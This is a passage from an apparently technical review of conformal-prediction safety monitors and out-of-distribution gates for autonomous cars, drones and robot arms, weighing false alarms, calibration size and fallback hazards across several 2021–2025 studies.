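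The nuScenes experiment can't measure how much these flags would impair driving. It is a replay with altered pedestrians rather than a closed-loop test, so the car followed its recorded path and did not react to anyone.

### Lost trips and over-caution

The crossing simulations do show how the gate affected normal driving. Contreras and colleagues ran each controller through ten normal crossings and ten attacks. A normal run succeeded if the car got past the pedestrian without a collision within the 6.3 seconds. The car with the gate succeeded in six of the ten normal runs. The same car without the gate, which always trusted the predicted path, succeeded in seven, but it had collisions when the pedestrian attacked. The gated car had no collisions in its 20 runs.

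The difference between 70% and 60% is a single run out of ten, which is too small to attribute to false flags. If both controllers had a true success rate of 65%, the ungated one would still succeed in more runs about 41% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 runs with each controller. A planner that adds a calibrated safety margin around the predicted path, with no gate, also succeeded in six of ten runs.

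Testing both cars with the same pedestrian and the same starting positions could have settled the question with far fewer runs. During a normal crossing, the gated and ungated cars follow the same plan until the first flag, and every flag is false, so any difference in outcome would have to come from a false flag. But the simulation chose the starting positions at random, and the paper doesn't say that the controllers shared them, so the lost run might have begun with the pedestrian in a more difficult place.

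Under the success measure, a car that stops to let someone finish crossing counts as unsuccessful if time runs out, even though it behaved well. Some of the failures may therefore be short delays.

The drawback of staying in the fallback is much clearer. In a further comparison, a car that used only the cautious controller avoided every collision but consistently failed to reach its goal. This controller avoids every place that a pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres a second. The road is 7.2 metres wide, so a person at one edge could be anywhere across it within 1.6 seconds. The car starts about 40 metres away at 10 metres a second and would need about four seconds to arrive, so a plan made at that distance has to treat the whole crossing as blocked.

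With 27 independent checks at the target rate, about 66% of valid runs would contain at least one false flag. If the gate latched, meaning it never handed control back after a flag, any flag raised before the car had passed the pedestrian would probably leave the car waiting until the end of the run. Dependence between checks would lower the 66%, but the recoverable gate's six successes out of ten would still be hard for a latching gate to match. The ability to hand control back therefore matters more in this task than a modest change in the false-flag rate.

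The evidence that the gate helps is also limited. Ten attacks without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The safety argument rests mainly on the fallback's design, which avoids a collision as long as the pedestrian can't exceed the assumed speed and the gate responds in time.

### Recalibrating after a poor result

If a gate performs worse than expected, Contreras and colleagues suggest recalibrating it after either reshuffling the training and calibration data or adding new independent points to the calibration set. They argue that repeating this makes a gate with the desired error rate increasingly likely.

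Using 400 independent calibration points instead of 100 reduces the standard deviation of the true false-flag rate from 1.9 to about 1.0 percentage points. The designer uses the whole larger set and doesn't have to choose between different versions of it.

Reshuffling is riskier because the designer decides when to stop. Repeated shuffles are likely to produce at least one gate close to its target, but also one that only looks good on the available test data. The guarantee covers a calibration set drawn once, not one chosen because it performed best out of several.

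The direction of the error depends on whether the designer is trying to reduce false flags or catch more OOD inputs. Suppose a designer with a 4% target calibrates a gate on each of five independent sets of 100 points. Keeping the gate with the fewest false flags gives an average false-flag rate of about 2%, which meets the target but sets the threshold higher than necessary. In the earlier bell-curve example, with OOD scores two standard deviations above valid ones, the share of missed OOD inputs would rise from about 40% to 52%. If the designer instead keeps the gate that catches the most OOD inputs, the average false-flag rate is about 6.4%, well above the target.

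These figures assume that the designer knows each gate's true rate. In practice, the designer would compare measured rates, and with only ten test walks, one unusual pedestrian could distort the result. Reshuffling until that pedestrian passes would fit the gate to a single walk. New shuffles of the same 100 walks also provide much less new information than five independent sets would.

A designer who reshuffles should set aside some walks that play no part in choosing the gate and use them once, for the final measurement. Reshuffling also can't help if the cause is something other than bad luck, such as pedestrians who walk differently from those in the recordings.

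### How many of the flags are correct

In the crossing experiment, 230 of the 500 checks were OOD, while on a real road such attacks would be very rare. The share of correct flags therefore has to be recalculated for realistic conditions. Suppose that 0.1% of checks are OOD and that the gate keeps its measured rates. In 100,000 checks, which take about 5.8 hours with a pedestrian in view, there would be:

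- 100 OOD checks, of which the gate flags about 91
- 99,900 valid checks, of which the gate flags about 4,440

Only 91 of the 4,531 flags, or about 2%, would be correct. Each simulated attack lasted 23 checks, so the 100 OOD checks would amount to four or five attacks, with roughly 1,000 false flags per attack.

The false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be correct. A conformal gate needs almost 1,100 calibration examples before it can flag anything at that rate, and many more to achieve the rate reliably. The stricter threshold would also miss more attacks, unless the score separated them very well from normal walking.

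The gate can be worthwhile even when most of its flags are false. With 49 false flags for every correct one, it is worthwhile if a correct flag prevents more than 49 times as much harm as a false one causes. The gate easily meets this condition if a false flag causes a fifth of a second of extra caution and a correct one prevents the car from hitting a pedestrian. If every flag called a human operator, the condition would be much harder to meet, because the operator would soon learn that almost all the calls were unnecessary.

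### Gates that restrict the permitted actions

In the driving examples, a flag switches the vehicle from one controller to another. Two methods from 2025 use the gate to determine the robot's allowed actions or settings, so a false flag removes a valid option.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. A safety filter uses these predictions to check every action the robot's ordinary controller proposes, and substitutes a safer one if the action could make a failure unavoidable. "Latent" refers to the model's compressed representation of the images.

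A world model can make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a conformal threshold, the filter treats the predicted step as a failure, just as it would a dropped block.

Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories but tolerate some high scores within each one. In the main simulation, the score of a trajectory is the 95th percentile of its disagreement values, and the threshold comes from 100 such scores with a 5% target. At least 95% of valid trajectories should then have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. On average, the gate should flag at most 9.75% of the steps in a valid trajectory. They chose the percentile because a threshold based on the maximum missed too many OOD steps.

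The filter forbids flagged steps and any state from which the robot can't avoid reaching one. A false flag can therefore make the filter forbid a region of valid states around the flagged step.

A simulation of a simple car shows how the threshold affects this region. The car moves at constant speed and has to stay away from an area that its training data never covered. Because the equations of motion are known, Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were safe. With the calibrated threshold, the filter wrongly rejected 7% of the safe states and correctly rejected 95% of the unsafe ones. With a stricter threshold, it rejected 15% of the safe states but only one percentage point more of the unsafe ones, 96%. With a looser threshold, it rejected just 2% of the safe states but only 43% of the unsafe ones.

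The main simulation measures the cost in unfinished tasks. A robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stays on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With gate, score based on lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
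| With gate, score based on total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Compared with a filter that considered only known failures, the better of these two gates reduced failures from 30% to 20% but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%. With 1,000 runs per filter, that increase is too large to be due to chance. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the task. An unfinished attempt is a minor nuisance compared with a failure that breaks something, but on a production line it may be as bad as a failure.

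The last two rows differ only in the score. The first score subtracts the randomness that each network already predicts, which leaves the disagreement due to missing training data. The second does not subtract this randomness, so it also rises in familiar situations that are hard to predict. Switching to the second score lowered failures by another two points but left 28% of attempts unfinished, and the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. Two gates with the same calibration procedure can therefore lead to very different completion rates, because the score determines which valid actions they block.

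Without a filter, the arm's controller failed in 41% of attempts, so many of the replacements were justified, and the share of replaced actions is not a false-flag rate. The bound of 9.75% also applies only to steps that resemble the recordings. Once the filter has replaced an action, the arm may enter situations that the controller alone would rarely have reached, and the gate may flag those too. An unnecessary replacement could then lead to further ones. The published figures don't separate these effects.

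### Discarding settings for a control barrier function

The second method concerns control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may approach danger. In the simplest case, the controller must keep the robot's remaining safety margin, h, from shrinking faster than α × h per second. Here α is a controller setting, not the target false-flag rate. With a margin of 2 metres, the robot may approach the obstacle at up to 2 metres a second if α is 1, but only 1 metre a second if α is 0.5.

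A low setting makes the robot slow or sends it on long detours, while a high one allows faster progress but may let the robot get so close that its brakes or motors can no longer satisfy the rule. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, adjust the setting while the robot moves. At each update, their method evaluates candidate settings around the previous one, using an ensemble of networks to predict the risk and progress for each. A conformal gate discards the candidates for which the networks' predictions differ too much. A second test removes those whose predicted risk is too high, and the controller applies the remaining candidate with the best expected progress.

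A false flag here discards a candidate setting that would have been safe. The robot loses little or nothing if other good candidates remain, but becomes over-cautious if only slow ones do. Kim and colleagues warn that a threshold set too low could leave no candidates. Their algorithm has no separate step for that case, so an engineer would have to choose a fallback, such as keeping the previous setting or returning to a conservative default.

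The calibration set is unusually large, at 200,000 simulated trajectories for each type of vehicle. The threshold comes from the highest disagreement on each trajectory and targets a 5% false-flag rate. With this many trajectories, the true rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set is no longer a concern.

But the test scenes deliberately differed from the training scenes in the number and arrangement of obstacles. The 5% bound doesn't cover such scenes, so the gate may well discard more good candidates there, where adaptation matters most.

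Kim and colleagues report that in simulations of ground vehicles and aircraft, their method was less conservative than controllers with a fixed setting, while collisions and unsolvable control problems remained rare. This suggests that a gate can make a robot less cautious overall if it lets a designer trust faster settings some of the time. But the comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't measure how much progress is lost when the gate wrongly discards candidates.

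### When the fallback is itself hazardous

So far, false flags have led to lost time or progress. They can also cause an accident if the fallback is dangerous in the situation where it takes over.

The crossing simulations can't show rear-end collisions, because the road contains only one car and one pedestrian. On a real road, sudden braking for no visible reason could cause one. At the measured rate of 4.4%, the gate would raise about 770 false flags in an hour of driving with a normally walking pedestrian in view. If one in 100,000 of these flags led to a collision, there would be a collision about every 130 hours of such driving.

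Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case fallback may be too conservative in crowded places. When many people are nearby, the areas they could reach soon cover all the free space, and the controller may find no plan that avoids those areas. The fallback also assumes that nobody moves faster than 4.5 metres a second. A cyclist could exceed this, so switching to the fallback would not guarantee safety even after a correct flag.

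A learned fallback may also be unreliable on the unusual inputs that trigger it. Seo and colleagues warn that their filter can act unpredictably, or even make a dangerous situation worse, if the robot starts in unfamiliar conditions. They therefore apply the gate to the replacement action as well. If the networks' predictions of that action's outcome also disagree, the robot halts and requests human help.

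They demonstrated this rule with a physical robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower. When the target block had a new colour but the predictions stayed reliable, the filter still corrected an unsafe push. When the camera images differed much more from the training data, the arm halted.

The second check protects against an unreliable fallback, but it can also raise false flags, and each one stops the robot until someone intervenes. The check also works only if stopping is safe. A robot arm can usually stop at any moment, but a car in a fast lane can't stop without risk, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight.

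## Simulations of monitors calibrated on danger instead of valid data

The gates described so far use thresholds set from valid data. The designer chooses the false-flag rate, and the quality of the score determines how many dangers get through. Some monitors instead use a threshold set from recorded failures. This lets the designer choose the miss rate, but the calibration doesn't limit how many valid inputs the monitor flags, which depends on the quality of the score. This approach makes sense where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary stop.

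### Setting the threshold from failures

The designer collects M independent examples of danger, such as the moments just before M simulated collisions, and gives each a score that tends to be higher in dangerous situations. For a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the j-th smallest of these scores, where

j = ⌊(M + 1)ε⌋,

and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score reaches the threshold. A new danger gets through only if its score is among the j lowest of the M + 1 danger scores. If the new danger is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance of this is at most j/(M + 1), and therefore at most ε.

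With 19 recorded failures and a permitted miss rate of 5%, j is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score of any recorded failure. With 18 failures, j is 0 and no threshold meets the target, so the monitor has to raise an alarm at every check. An engineer would notice this on the first day. A gate calibrated on too few valid examples never flags anything, and an engineer might not notice that until an accident.

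The number of false flags depends on how much the scores of valid and dangerous inputs overlap. Suppose that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the dangerous scores centre either two or four standard deviations above the valid ones:

| Permitted miss rate | False-flag rate per check, curves two deviations apart | False-flag rate per check, curves four deviations apart |
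|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

When the curves are two deviations apart, reducing the permitted miss rate from 10% to 1% moves the threshold from 0.72 to −0.33. That is below the average valid score, so the monitor flags most valid inputs. Fixing this would require a better score. Recording more failures would not help, because these figures already assume that the designer knows both curves exactly.

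### Warnings for driving and grasping

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an extended account of an early system of this kind, which dates from 2021. A model predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the system turns the prediction into a score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The calibration data also record what really happened, so the engineers can pick out the situations in which the true distance fell below a chosen limit. The system uses the predicted scores from those dangerous situations to set its warning threshold. A low score means danger here, so the formulas are mirror images of the ones above.

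The rule is slightly stricter than the counting argument requires. It needs more than 1/ε − 1 dangerous examples, or at least 20 for a 5% miss rate, and Luo and colleagues found about 30 enough for good results. One sentence in their paper claims a 5% false positive rate from about 30 examples, but the rest of the argument shows that they mean the false negative rate. Calibrating on dangerous examples alone gives no guarantee about false flags.

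They also prove a lower limit on false flags when dangerous examples are scarce. Any monitor that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from M dangerous examples must have a false-flag rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% miss rate, it must flag at least half of all valid inputs, however good the score is. The limit falls to zero at 19 examples.

Luo and colleagues overstate how many examples their average guarantee saves by comparing the roughly 1/ε it needs with the 1/ε² that a standard inequality requires for a guarantee about one fixed monitor. For a 5% miss rate and 90% confidence, the inequality requires about 460 dangerous examples, but the exact binomial calculation requires only 45, as it did for false flags. Compared with that calculation, the average guarantee saves a little over half of the examples.

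The driving tests used recorded scenes from nuScenes and a larger Lyft data set, with Trajectron++ as the prediction model. The calibration sets contained roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples, each from a different scene. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within its bound, and the false-flag rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

In these tests, a situation counted as dangerous when another road user came too close by a weighted measure of distance, even if no collision followed. Many road users in the recordings probably never came near the car, which would make a low false-flag rate easier to reach than in dense traffic. The tests replayed recordings, so no driver reacted to a warning.

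With a 6% target, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across splits, which is ordinary for about 50 dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues call the variance very low, but a designer who sets a 6% target could easily measure 10%.

False flags were more common in the grasping test, where a network predicted whether a robot gripper would pick up and carry a synthetic object. The system flagged 11% of the grasps that would have succeeded when the permitted miss rate was 5%, and 4% when it was 10%. The figures would be similar, 9% and 4%, if the scores for successful and failed grasps followed bell curves of equal width with means three standard deviations apart.

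Luo and colleagues then mixed random noise into the grasping score. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-flag rate rose with the amount of noise. When the score was pure noise, the system flagged 90% to 95% of good grasps. With a score like this, a gate calibrated on valid data would miss almost every danger.

Because the threshold depends only on dangerous examples, engineers can seek out dangerous situations without distorting the calibration. In a test on nuScenes, Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to raise the share of dangerous ones, and the results changed little.

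### Calibration at the first perception fault

Sinha and colleagues adapted this method in 2023 for systems that make many checks in each run. Their monitor has to detect perception faults, which are estimation errors larger than the controller can tolerate. From each recorded run, they take only the anomaly score at the first fault. These scores are independent if the runs are, even though successive camera frames within a run are not.

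Limiting the chance that the monitor fails to raise an alarm at that one moment is enough to limit misses over a whole run. An alarm at an earlier check also prevents a miss, so extra checks can only lower the miss rate. But they also add false flags, and because the monitor latches, a single false flag ends the mission. The guarantee limits the miss rate per run but not the false-flag rate.

The number of recorded faults must exceed 1/δ − 1, where δ is the permitted miss rate. A 5% miss rate needs at least 20 faults and a 1% miss rate at least 100. With fewer, the monitor always raises an alarm. Runs without a fault don't count, so if one run in four contains a fault, a 1% miss rate takes about 400 runs.

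The designer can also influence false flags by changing what counts as a fault. If the controller tolerates larger errors, the monitor is less likely to trigger the fallback, but the controller must keep wider safety margins throughout the trip, which makes driving or flying less efficient.

### The taxiing simulations

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic images. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the heading error of an aircraft taxiing down a runway and its distance from the centre line. The network's 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings. Test runs began in clear weather, but rain, snow or other conditions could reduce visibility during the run. An estimate counted as faulty if it was wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres.

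The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear-morning images. After an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. During the calibration runs, a supervisor with access to the aircraft's true position triggered the fallback at the first fault.

The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. The false-flag rate here is the share of runs in which the fallback started although no fault ever occurred. It was close to zero for permitted miss rates as low as 5%. When the permitted miss rate was 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

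The false-flag rate was probably low partly because heavy weather changes the whole image, so faulty and ordinary frames had quite different scores. The definition of a false flag was also lenient, since an alarm did not count as false if the run would have developed a fault, even well after the alarm.

More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback started would otherwise have ended in a failure such as leaving the runway. The rest would have stayed safe without the stop, even if the position estimate had exceeded the tolerance. An operator would probably regard those stops as false alarms too. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose tuning future monitors to detect only faults that lead to a failure.

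### Keeping a safe place within reach

A false flag is less dangerous if the fallback is safe at any moment. To ensure this, Sinha and colleagues define a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe without its camera-based estimate. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a region.

At every step, their controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that share the same first action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps for any wind and estimation errors within the assumed limits. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot follows the fallback plan it already has, which doesn't depend on the suspect image.

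The safety proof assumes that no perception fault occurred before the alarm. This is true of any false flag in a run without faults, so the robot can safely reach the recovery region after a false flag at any point in such a run, as long as the wind stays within its limits and the remaining sensors work.

In a simulation, a drone has to cross a strip of ground that represents a busy road, where it must not land. It slows down and keeps a landing area on the near side within reach until it has found a plan for landing on the far side, then crosses. A comparison controller that looks for a landing plan only after the vision system has failed has to crash-land on the road.

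The drone therefore flies more slowly on every crossing, even if the monitor never raises a flag. The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they don't provide a false-flag rate.

A false flag is still a problem because it ends the trip, whereas the system of Contreras and colleagues can recover from one. The engineer must also define the recovery region correctly. The taxiing simulation treats a stopped aircraft as safe, but on a real runway another aircraft might be about to land.

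### Early warnings for test pilots

Test pilots perform risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown, and need a warning early enough to abort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that should raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds before an aircraft becomes unsafe. In the paper's simulations, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for another second. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the strength of gravity.

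A linear model uses the last three sets of readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The score measures how close the predicted state is to the nearest recorded unsafe example relative to the nearest safe one, and the monitor raises an alarm if it is too close.

Each calibration set contained 50 unsafe simulated flights, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/51, or about 2%. The experiment used ten such sets and 500 test trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate across the tested range.

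The study also measured power, the share of safe flights that finish without an alarm at any check. This equals 100% minus the false-flag rate per trajectory. The paper plots power without stating figures and describes it as good throughout the range. Dropping the prediction step, or replacing it with a general method for compressing the readings, lowered power.

The only alternative that did better used the predicted sideways acceleration directly as the score. This works when the danger is a known limit on one measurable quantity, but structural damage and other complicated failures may have no such simple score.

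The monitor builds on a method from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). It uses every recorded failure both as an example for comparison and as a calibration point. Each failure's calibration score leaves out the failure itself, as in leave-one-out calibration with nearest neighbours. The paper proves that the average miss-rate guarantee still holds despite this reuse, which matters when there are only 25 or 50 failures.

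They also use the permitted miss rate ε to bound the overall risk. If a share β of runs would become unsafe, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. In one simulation, a quadcopter crashed into unknown obstacles in 52% of runs. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, the bound was 10.4%. Stopping at each alarm reduced the measured crash rate to 4% in 50 test runs.

If a system fails in only 1% of runs and its monitor is permitted to miss 20% of failures, at most 0.2% of runs would fail without a warning. The designer of a fairly reliable robot may therefore be able to accept a higher miss rate in exchange for fewer false flags. In the example with bell curves two standard deviations apart, permitting 20% misses instead of 5% reduces the false-flag rate from 36% to 12%.

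### Unfamiliar inputs that are not dangerous

An input can be far from the training data without causing harm, because the learned component may handle it or the rest of the system may absorb the error. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

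Under many settings, the system's movements became very different from those in training while the pole and cart stayed well within their safety limits. A gate that detects unfamiliar movements would have flagged them even though they were harmless.

In a more direct comparison, Feldman and colleagues used quadcopter simulations to test one score that measured only the distance to recorded safe flights and another that used both safe and unsafe flights. They calibrated both on the same 25 failures and repeated the experiment 20 times. Both met the miss-rate guarantee, but the score based only on safe flights raised many more false alarms, because a new starting position could be far from every recorded safe flight.

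### Predicting a violation of a safety rule

Lin and colleagues propose monitoring the safety requirement itself, for example that a car stays at least 0.3 metres from every wall for the next five steps. A network predicts the car's path, and the monitor calculates the smallest margin by which that path meets the requirement. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

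The calibration uses neither valid examples nor recorded failures. The allowance comes from recent prediction errors, through a method called adaptive conformal prediction. After each check, the method updates a working error rate:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target share of errors larger than the allowance, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With δ = 10% and γ = 0.005, each error above the allowance lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to enlarge the allowance. Every other check raises the rate by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one error in ten exceeds the allowance.

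This long-run average holds for any data, including successive moments of one drive and changing conditions, but it is less informative for a short run. After T checks, the share of excessive errors can exceed 10% by up to 21/T, so the bound for 200 checks is about 20.5%. The bound also limits prediction errors rather than missed dangers, and the errors may cluster where they matter most. Lin and colleagues saw performance drop suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

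Poor predictions in unfamiliar conditions enlarge the allowance and cause more false alarms. To limit this, Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. The system saves the situations it predicted badly, sorts them into groups and later trains an additional predictor for each group. During operation, it selects the predictor that best matches the recent movements.

They tested the monitor on a small simulated car in a hallway and on a race car among other vehicles. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicts, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Each entry gives recall first and precision second:

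| Unfamiliar condition | Prediction with no allowance | Adaptive allowance | Adaptive allowance with incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five of 21 laser readings missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, noisy laser readings | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

Incremental learning made recall high in all three conditions, but between 21% and 41% of the alarms were still false. It also lowered precision when laser readings were missing. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common violations are, so it is not a false-flag rate.

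Monitors calibrated on danger also raised false alarms in conditions like those in training. For the small car in these conditions, the adaptive allowance without incremental learning had 90% recall and 56% precision, so 44% of its alarms were false.

Lin and colleagues did not run an OOD gate on the same drives, so we can't tell from their results how many unnecessary stops their approach avoids. Their monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, while the missing or noisy readings affected only the driving controller. In a real car, failing sensors might give the safety monitor wrong positions too.

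### Scarce failures and new kinds of failure

Failures are hard to collect from any system good enough to deploy. If one run in 1,000 fails, recording 20 failures takes about 20,000 runs, whereas almost every run yields a valid example. Simulation makes failures easier to collect. Luo and colleagues argue that it is practical for engineers to collect a new set when conditions change, because about 50 dangerous examples are enough.

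A simulator may not produce every failure that can occur in the real system. The flight-test study drew the aircraft's characteristics at random from an assumed range. If the real aircraft's characteristics fall outside that range, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the aircraft may fail in a way unlike any of the 50 recorded failures.

Sinha and colleagues account for this risk by adding the total variation distance between recorded and new faults to their bound on missed faults. The false-flag limit of Bista and colleagues rises in much the same way for valid inputs. If 20% of new faults come from a cause absent from the calibration runs, such as a cracked lens, and the rest resemble the recorded ones, a 5% bound on missed faults rises to 25%.

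Changing the controller can also produce new failures. In the quadcopter simulation, Feldman and colleagues first made the planner always avoid the region where the recorded failures suggested danger. The crash rate fell only from 52% to 36%, because the new planner often flew close to the edge of that region, where the old failures were a poor guide to danger. A second version used the original planner until there was a warning, then steered towards a recorded safe flight and later returned control to the original planner. It crashed in 6% of runs.

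A score based on recorded failures can also miss a new danger that resembles a safe example more than it resembles any recorded failure. An OOD gate may catch that danger because it is unusual. In Seo and colleagues' block-pulling simulation, adding an OOD gate to a filter for known failures prevented more failures but left more attempts unfinished.

A system that stops when either monitor raises an alarm covers more kinds of danger, but the monitors' false flags can add up.

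## Trials on physical robots

A simulator can produce hundreds of calibration runs overnight, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after each run. Most of the monitors below therefore had only about ten calibration runs per task, fewer than a target false-flag rate of 5% requires.

The robots in these trials follow learned policies, which are networks trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The monitor must detect when the policy is failing. Researchers in this field count a false alarm whenever a monitor flags a run in which the robot completes its task. These false alarms include harmless-novelty flags as well as false flags, because a robot can succeed in a setting unlike any in the calibration runs.

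### A robot that keeps changing its plan

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a monitor called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It works with policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If each plan covers 16 actions and the robot carries out four before planning again, successive plans overlap by 12 steps. In normal operation, the plans should agree on those steps. If they keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the robot may well hit it.

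The policies choose at random among several reasonable ways of doing a task, so two plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore draws a batch of possible plans at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between successive batches over the time steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and its final value is the highest score of the run. Setting the threshold from the final totals of successful runs is therefore a form of trajectory calibration, with the same bound per run. The dissertation gives two reasons for limiting false alarms. Each false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded, and a warning should most likely mean a real failure.

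In the hardware trial, a mobile robot with one arm had to push a chair under a table. STAC's threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from ten successful runs, for a target false-flag rate of 5%. STAC flagged one of ten successful test runs and eight of ten failed ones, with an average detection time of 9.8 seconds.

In normal use, an alarm stops the robot. In this trial, the runs must have continued after an alarm, because a flagged run counts as a false alarm only if the robot finishes the task. The trial therefore measured how often STAC raised alarms, but not the effects of stopping.

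One false alarm in ten runs is weak evidence about the true rate. Exactly one false alarm would occur in about 32% of ten-run trials if the monitor's true rate were 5%, and in about 27% if it were 20%.

With only ten calibration runs, no finite threshold could guarantee the 5% target either. The plain 95th percentile of ten scores is the highest score or, in software that interpolates, a value between the two highest. With such a threshold, the false-alarm rate would average between 9% and 18%, even if every new run came from the same source as the calibration runs.

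The simulated results in the same work are based on more data. In one task, two mobile robots had to close a box. With 50 calibration runs and the same 5% target, one version of STAC flagged 6% of successful runs with familiar boxes and 7% with boxes of other sizes, while catching at least 99% of the failures.

STAC did much worse in simulations where the robot planned consistently but still failed, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44% of these failures. The dissertation therefore combines it with a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. The model uses the video so far to assess whether the robot is making progress. The robot stops if either monitor raises an alarm.

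The combination caught 93% of these simulated failures and raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. In the chair trial, the vision-language model alone caught nine of the ten failures with no false alarms, and the combination caught all ten with one false alarm. The model has no conformal threshold, so the bound on false alarms doesn't cover it. It is also slow, taking an average of 14 seconds to respond.

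### Success in a new setting

A monitor can flag every successful run in a new setting without breaking its guarantee. This happened in the simulated box-closing task, where three monitors tested alongside STAC measured how far the robot's camera images were from those in the calibration runs. With familiar boxes, these monitors flagged between 2% and 5% of successful runs, in line with the 5% target. When the boxes had other sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors flagged every successful run.

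Runs with boxes of other sizes come from a different distribution than the calibration runs, so the bound doesn't limit how often they are flagged. The image-based monitors correctly detected that the boxes looked unfamiliar, but this didn't indicate that the robot would fail. STAC raised few alarms in these runs because the policy's plans usually stayed consistent when the policy could handle the new box.

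*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives the same reason for its false-alarm rates missing their targets. Its guarantees apply to runs like those in calibration, but its tests also included changed settings. The paper notes that earlier work, including the original study of STAC, reported the same mismatch. It lists all 20 test runs from the chair trial as having changed settings, so the single false alarm there doesn't test the bound.

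### Requiring two alarms at once

The same paper presents a monitor called FIPER, which tries to separate harmless novelty from approaching failure by requiring two kinds of evidence.

The first is unfamiliar observations, which FIPER detects with two networks. Both receive the policy's internal representation of the camera images. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. Their outputs should differ more for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones, so FIPER uses the difference as the score.

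The second is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER draws a batch of plans from the policy, divides the space around the robot into small cells and measures how widely the planned positions scatter across them. If the policy is choosing between two clear routes, its plans fall in a few cells, even when the routes are far apart, whereas an uncertain policy's plans spread over many.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent planning steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. Its false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed the rate from using either score alone.

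The hardware tests covered two tasks. In one, a robot arm had to fold a rope into the shape of a pretzel, starting from changed rope positions. The other reused the recordings from the chair trial. Each task had ten successful runs for calibration and 20 test runs, all in changed settings. The monitors scored recorded runs, so no alarm stopped a robot. The results are averages over ten targets from 1% to 10%:

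| Hardware task | Unfamiliar observations alone | Uncertain actions alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a rope | 33% false alarms, 77% of failures caught | 36% false alarms, 100% caught | 30% false alarms, 100% caught |
| Pushing a chair | 39% false alarms, 98% caught | 40% false alarms, 100% caught | 7% false alarms, 100% caught |

Requiring both alarms to go off removed most of the false alarms in the chair task, because the two alarms were mostly wrong on different runs. It removed few in the rope task, where they were usually wrong on the same runs.

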